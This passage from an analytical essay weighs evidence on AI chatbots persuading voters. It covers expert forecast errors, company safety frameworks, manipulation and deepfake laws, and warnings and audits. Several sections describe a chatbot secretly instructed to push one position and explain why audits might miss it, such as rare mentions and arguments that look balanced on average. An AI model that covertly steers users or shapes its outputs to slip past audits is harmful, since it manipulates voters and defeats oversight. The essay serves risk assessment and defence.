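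Funding is also an unreliable guide to a study's findings. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, paid for the stealth experiment, but Velez and colleagues found less danger than many people had feared.

A better way to detect whether incentives influence an expert is to compare her public statements with forecasts she is paid to get right. If she warns in public of a stolen election but forecasts a shift of under half a point, her incentives are probably affecting what she says more than what she believes. Independent tests also help, and Google DeepMind has published the materials from its nine studies so researchers with no stake in the company can repeat them.

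### Future models and confident experts

An estimate based on current chatbots can be too low for later ones, particularly if several factors change at once. If better models double the effect on each person reached and wider use doubles the number of people reached, the 10,000 votes in the example become 40,000. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, so an expert who expects no change should justify that assumption as carefully as one who expects a tenfold increase.

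Short experiments might miss a risk that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Over a long relationship, a chatbot could change someone's views in steps too small to notice. Testing this would need a study that lasted much longer than eight weeks and gave each person many more than one or two persuasive conversations. The paper also describes how a chatbot can adjust its approach with every reply, but ordinary persuasion experiments already include this.

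Experts who overrate their own resistance to persuasion may overlook people like themselves as potential targets. A chatbot that changed the mind of one defence ministry adviser could do more damage than one that changed several thousand votes. Most experiments recruit members of the public, so their results are weak evidence about officials. Running the same experiments on officials would provide better evidence and show whether their confidence in their own resistance is justified.

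### Why a blanket discount fails

Someone who suspects a third-person effect might simply divide every expert's estimate by three. Suppose that the true figure in the million-voter example is 10,000, and that three experts make these forecasts:

| Expert | Reach | Effect on people reached | Forecast | Forecast divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 100% | 21 pp | 210,000 | 70,000 |
| Owen | 50% | 2 pp | 10,000 | about 3,300 |
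| Grace | 5% | 2 pp | 1,000 | about 330 |

The discount leaves Nadia's estimate seven times too high, makes Owen's correct estimate three times too low, and moves Grace's from ten times too low to thirty times too low. Correcting Nadia's choice of experiment and Grace's estimate of reach would have fixed both errors and kept Owen's forecast correct.

Reducing forecasts by a fixed factor makes sense when the factor comes from the same people's record on the same kind of question, as DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend. Experts on AI persuasion have no such record yet. A factor taken from studies of students and newspaper articles would be a guess. The factor can't be based on the size of an expert's self-other gap either, because that gap may be accurate. A reduction may also correct the same error twice if an expert has already lowered her estimate after reading about the stealth experiment.

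### How to ask experts for estimates

A survey can reveal most of these errors if it asks for each part of an estimate separately. It should first describe one actor, one method and one date. For example, a company whose chatbot a quarter of voters use every week might secretly instruct it to favour one side of a ballot measure for the eight weeks before a vote in November 2028. Each expert would then answer five questions:

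1. What percentage of all voters will read at least one argument for that side from the chatbot?
2. By how many percentage points will the arguments raise support among those voters, measured immediately afterwards?
3. What fraction of that rise will remain on election day?
4. By how many points would the same arguments raise support among experts in your field?
5. By how many points would they raise the chance that you would vote for that side?

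Multiplying the first three answers gives the lasting shift among all voters. The organisers should show each expert the result and let her revise her answers, because people often don't realise what their answers imply together. An expert who answers 20%, 5 points and one half has predicted a shift of half a point. If she meant 5 points, she can work out which answer to change. Comparing her estimates of the rise among voters, among experts in her field and in herself would also show whether she thinks she differs from her colleagues or only that her colleagues differ from the public.

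Asking experts to estimate reach and effect separately makes it possible to find the source of an error. Suppose an expert predicts the results of a field experiment among regular users of a chatbot. She expects the arguments to reach 80% of them and raise support by 5 points among those reached, a shift of 4 points overall. The experiment finds that the arguments reach 51% and raise support by 2 points among those reached, or about 1 point overall. She overestimated reach by a factor of 1.6 and the effect among those reached by a factor of 2.5. If the organisers had asked only for the overall shift, they would know that her forecast was about four times too high but not why.

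A single result isn't enough to separate bias from bad luck, so experts should forecast many experiments before the results are known. With each forecast, they should give a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true result. Over 20 experiments, about 18 of an expert's ranges should contain it. If only ten do, she is overconfident. If all ten misses are too high, she also has a consistent bias, which the organisers can measure and correct for in her later forecasts.

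Estimates also go out of date. The organisers should ask for new estimates when a new model does much better on a standard persuasion test or when people start using chatbots differently. Use can change quickly; election-related conversations with Claude rose tenfold in about six weeks before the 2026 midterms.

### The case for precaution

An official may have good reason to act on a danger that is probably small, because a small shift in votes can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. In the million-voter example, if 10,000 people switch sides, the margin changes by 20,000 votes, enough to reverse any result closer than 2 points.

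Missing a real threat may also cost much more than guarding against an imaginary one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a company will secretly use its chatbot to decide an election, and that this would do $10 billion of harm. A programme of audits that prevented half of such attempts would prevent $250 million of harm on average. It would be worth paying $200 million for, even though there is a 95% chance that nobody would have made the attempt.

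She can be cautious without exaggerating the 5%. If she raised it to 20% to be safe, the programme would seem to be worth up to $1 billion. But the $10 billion already reflects how bad a missed threat would be, so raising the probability would count the same concern twice. Forecasters should give their honest estimates and let decision-makers judge how much safety is worth.

El-Sayed and colleagues also argue for caution because people review very few of users' conversations with AI, so harm could spread before anyone noticed. They add that many philosophers consider manipulation wrong in itself, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for herself. On that view, a company that secretly manipulated a million voters would have wronged them even if none changed their vote. This is a reason to restrict manipulation, but not to raise the estimate of how many votes it would change.

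### The costs of alarm

Simon and Altay argue that warnings about AI manipulating elections may make people lose trust in the results, become less satisfied with democracy and stop taking part. The danger is greatest after a close race, when the losing side is looking for reasons to reject the outcome. People can react this way if they think AI influenced others but not themselves, so the third-person effect could damage an election even if AI persuaded nobody.

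Alarm may also make people doubt true news. A voter who has heard that anything could be AI-generated has an easy excuse to dismiss a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe.

Simon and Altay also worry that governments will respond with broad rules that restrict legitimate political speech, and that attention to AI will distract from older threats to elections, such as voter intimidation and weak campaign finance laws. Much of their argument is about what could happen, and they accept that underreacting to AI may do more harm in the long run than overreacting.

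Officials' public statements cause many of these harms, while most of the benefits of precaution come from their other actions. For example, inspectors can check chatbots for hidden political instructions without telling voters that AI is stealing their election. But a law that restricts what people may publish does harm even if a government introduces it quietly.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models' ability to act on their own, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the list to three areas and left persuasion out. OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected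 that persuasion was no longer even on the company's list of risks to research.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four serious risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three and divides each into three levels of danger. It does neither for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring models after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing them beforehand.

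Monitoring can catch a foreign government that uses ChatGPT to write propaganda. It also provides evidence of how often people make such attempts, which a test before release cannot. But if a company secretly instructed its own chatbot to favour a candidate, the company would be monitoring itself. And because OpenAI gives no estimate of the harm from manipulation, nobody can check whether it rates the danger too high or too low.

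Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to severe additional harm. Google advises against very costly protection from theft for such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly than harm from some other dangers and society could defend itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of manipulation and independent external testing, which should reduce the influence of the company's incentive to reassure.

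Google's threshold depends on harm, which depends on reach. The studies King describes measure how a model affects people who are already talking to it. To judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, Google would also need to estimate how many people a manipulator could bring into such conversations, and for how long.

Neither company seems to have based its policy on an exaggerated view of how gullible the public is. Both treat manipulation more tentatively than cyberattacks or biological weapons. This may be right for current models, or it may underrate a danger that is hard to test.

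### Laws on manipulation and deepfakes

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban does not depend on an estimate of how many people AI can persuade. A chatbot that changed many votes with relevant and accurate facts would probably fall outside it, while a deceptive chatbot could break the law by seriously harming a single person.

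Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation by their most advanced models. The code covers attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as large populations, so it includes people whom a confident expert might overlook. But OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of assessing manipulation, which suggests that companies can't yet measure the risk as well as the code requires.

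Many American laws on AI and elections deal with deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio and video. Montana's law required campaigns to disclose them, according to *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026). A political committee distributed flyers with photographs of candidates that it had altered by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the committee sued the state.

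In September 2026 a federal court barred Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, but not against anyone else. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026) reports that the ruling protected the committee's use of AI-generated advertisements in that year's election.

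The court objected to the law's breadth, so a more accurate estimate of how persuasive deepfakes are might not have saved it. But lawmakers writing a narrower law would benefit from knowing which fakes mislead voters and whether a disclosure helps. Most of the evidence that AI is highly persuasive comes from conversations rather than images, so it offers little support for laws of this kind. A candidate may still deserve protection from a false picture that changes no votes, just as people can sue over a libel that few readers believed.

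### Labels, warnings and audits

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to offer little protection. PsyPost reports that such labels do not stop people from believing political messages, and *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that they do not reliably reduce a message's influence. Learning that a machine wrote an argument does not give a reader any reason to think the argument is wrong.

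Warning people that a chatbot may have been instructed to persuade them works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. A general warning may therefore be enough, which is useful because nobody can know in advance what every chatbot will argue.

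The 48% reduction that Orchinik and Rand report is an average of the percentage reductions on each topic. In points, the warnings reduced an average shift of 8.4 by about 2.1, or about a quarter. Both figures are correct, but they weight the topics differently, so an official should not count on a warning to halve the effect on issues where chatbots move people most.

Warnings could also make people resist accurate information. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning makes a chatbot less effective at correcting a false belief. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about a chatbot's political bias made it less persuasive even though it was correcting economic misconceptions. Politicians who attack chatbots as biased may therefore make their supporters more resistant to accurate information as well as propaganda.

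Longer training may help people tell the difference. Fan and colleagues had some participants act as a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word and choosing between answers. Others watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then asked participants for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a hotel.

The training lowered the odds of a participant going along with the chatbot by 42%. If half of the untrained participants had gone along with it, about 37% of the trained ones would have. With only 274 participants, the reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The training also made people less likely to give to the charity, so it did not affect only harmful persuasion. But among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 against $63)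 and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61).

Supporters of literacy training can overestimate how many people it reaches, the same mistake that people who fear chatbots can make about chatbots. If a warning halves a chatbot's effect on those who read it, but only one voter in ten does, the total effect falls by 5%. Companies could show a warning to every user, but a company secretly trying to persuade people would have little reason to.

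Auditing a chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions does not depend on voters' attention, but the stealth experiment suggests that such audits could miss hidden instructions in two ways. The chatbot raised UBI in only 3.4% of conversations, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three mentions. Questions about jobs and taxes would reveal the pattern sooner. The chatbot also argued against each user's view, so its answers might look balanced on average. Auditors would need test accounts that appear to belong to people with different political opinions.

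Velez and colleagues note that a general slant to the left or right would be easier to detect than a campaign on one issue, because it would affect answers on many subjects. More forceful persuasion might also put users off. The researchers had the chatbot respond to the opening messages of real conversations, and a program that predicts users' preferences rated the replies written under openly persuasive instructions 0.41 standard deviations lower than the stealth ones.

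Audits work best on companies whose chatbots are open to the public. They would not detect a foreign government that ran a freely available model on its own computers and posted the output through fake accounts. Voters who had learned to ask who might be behind a persuasive message would have some protection against such a campaign too.
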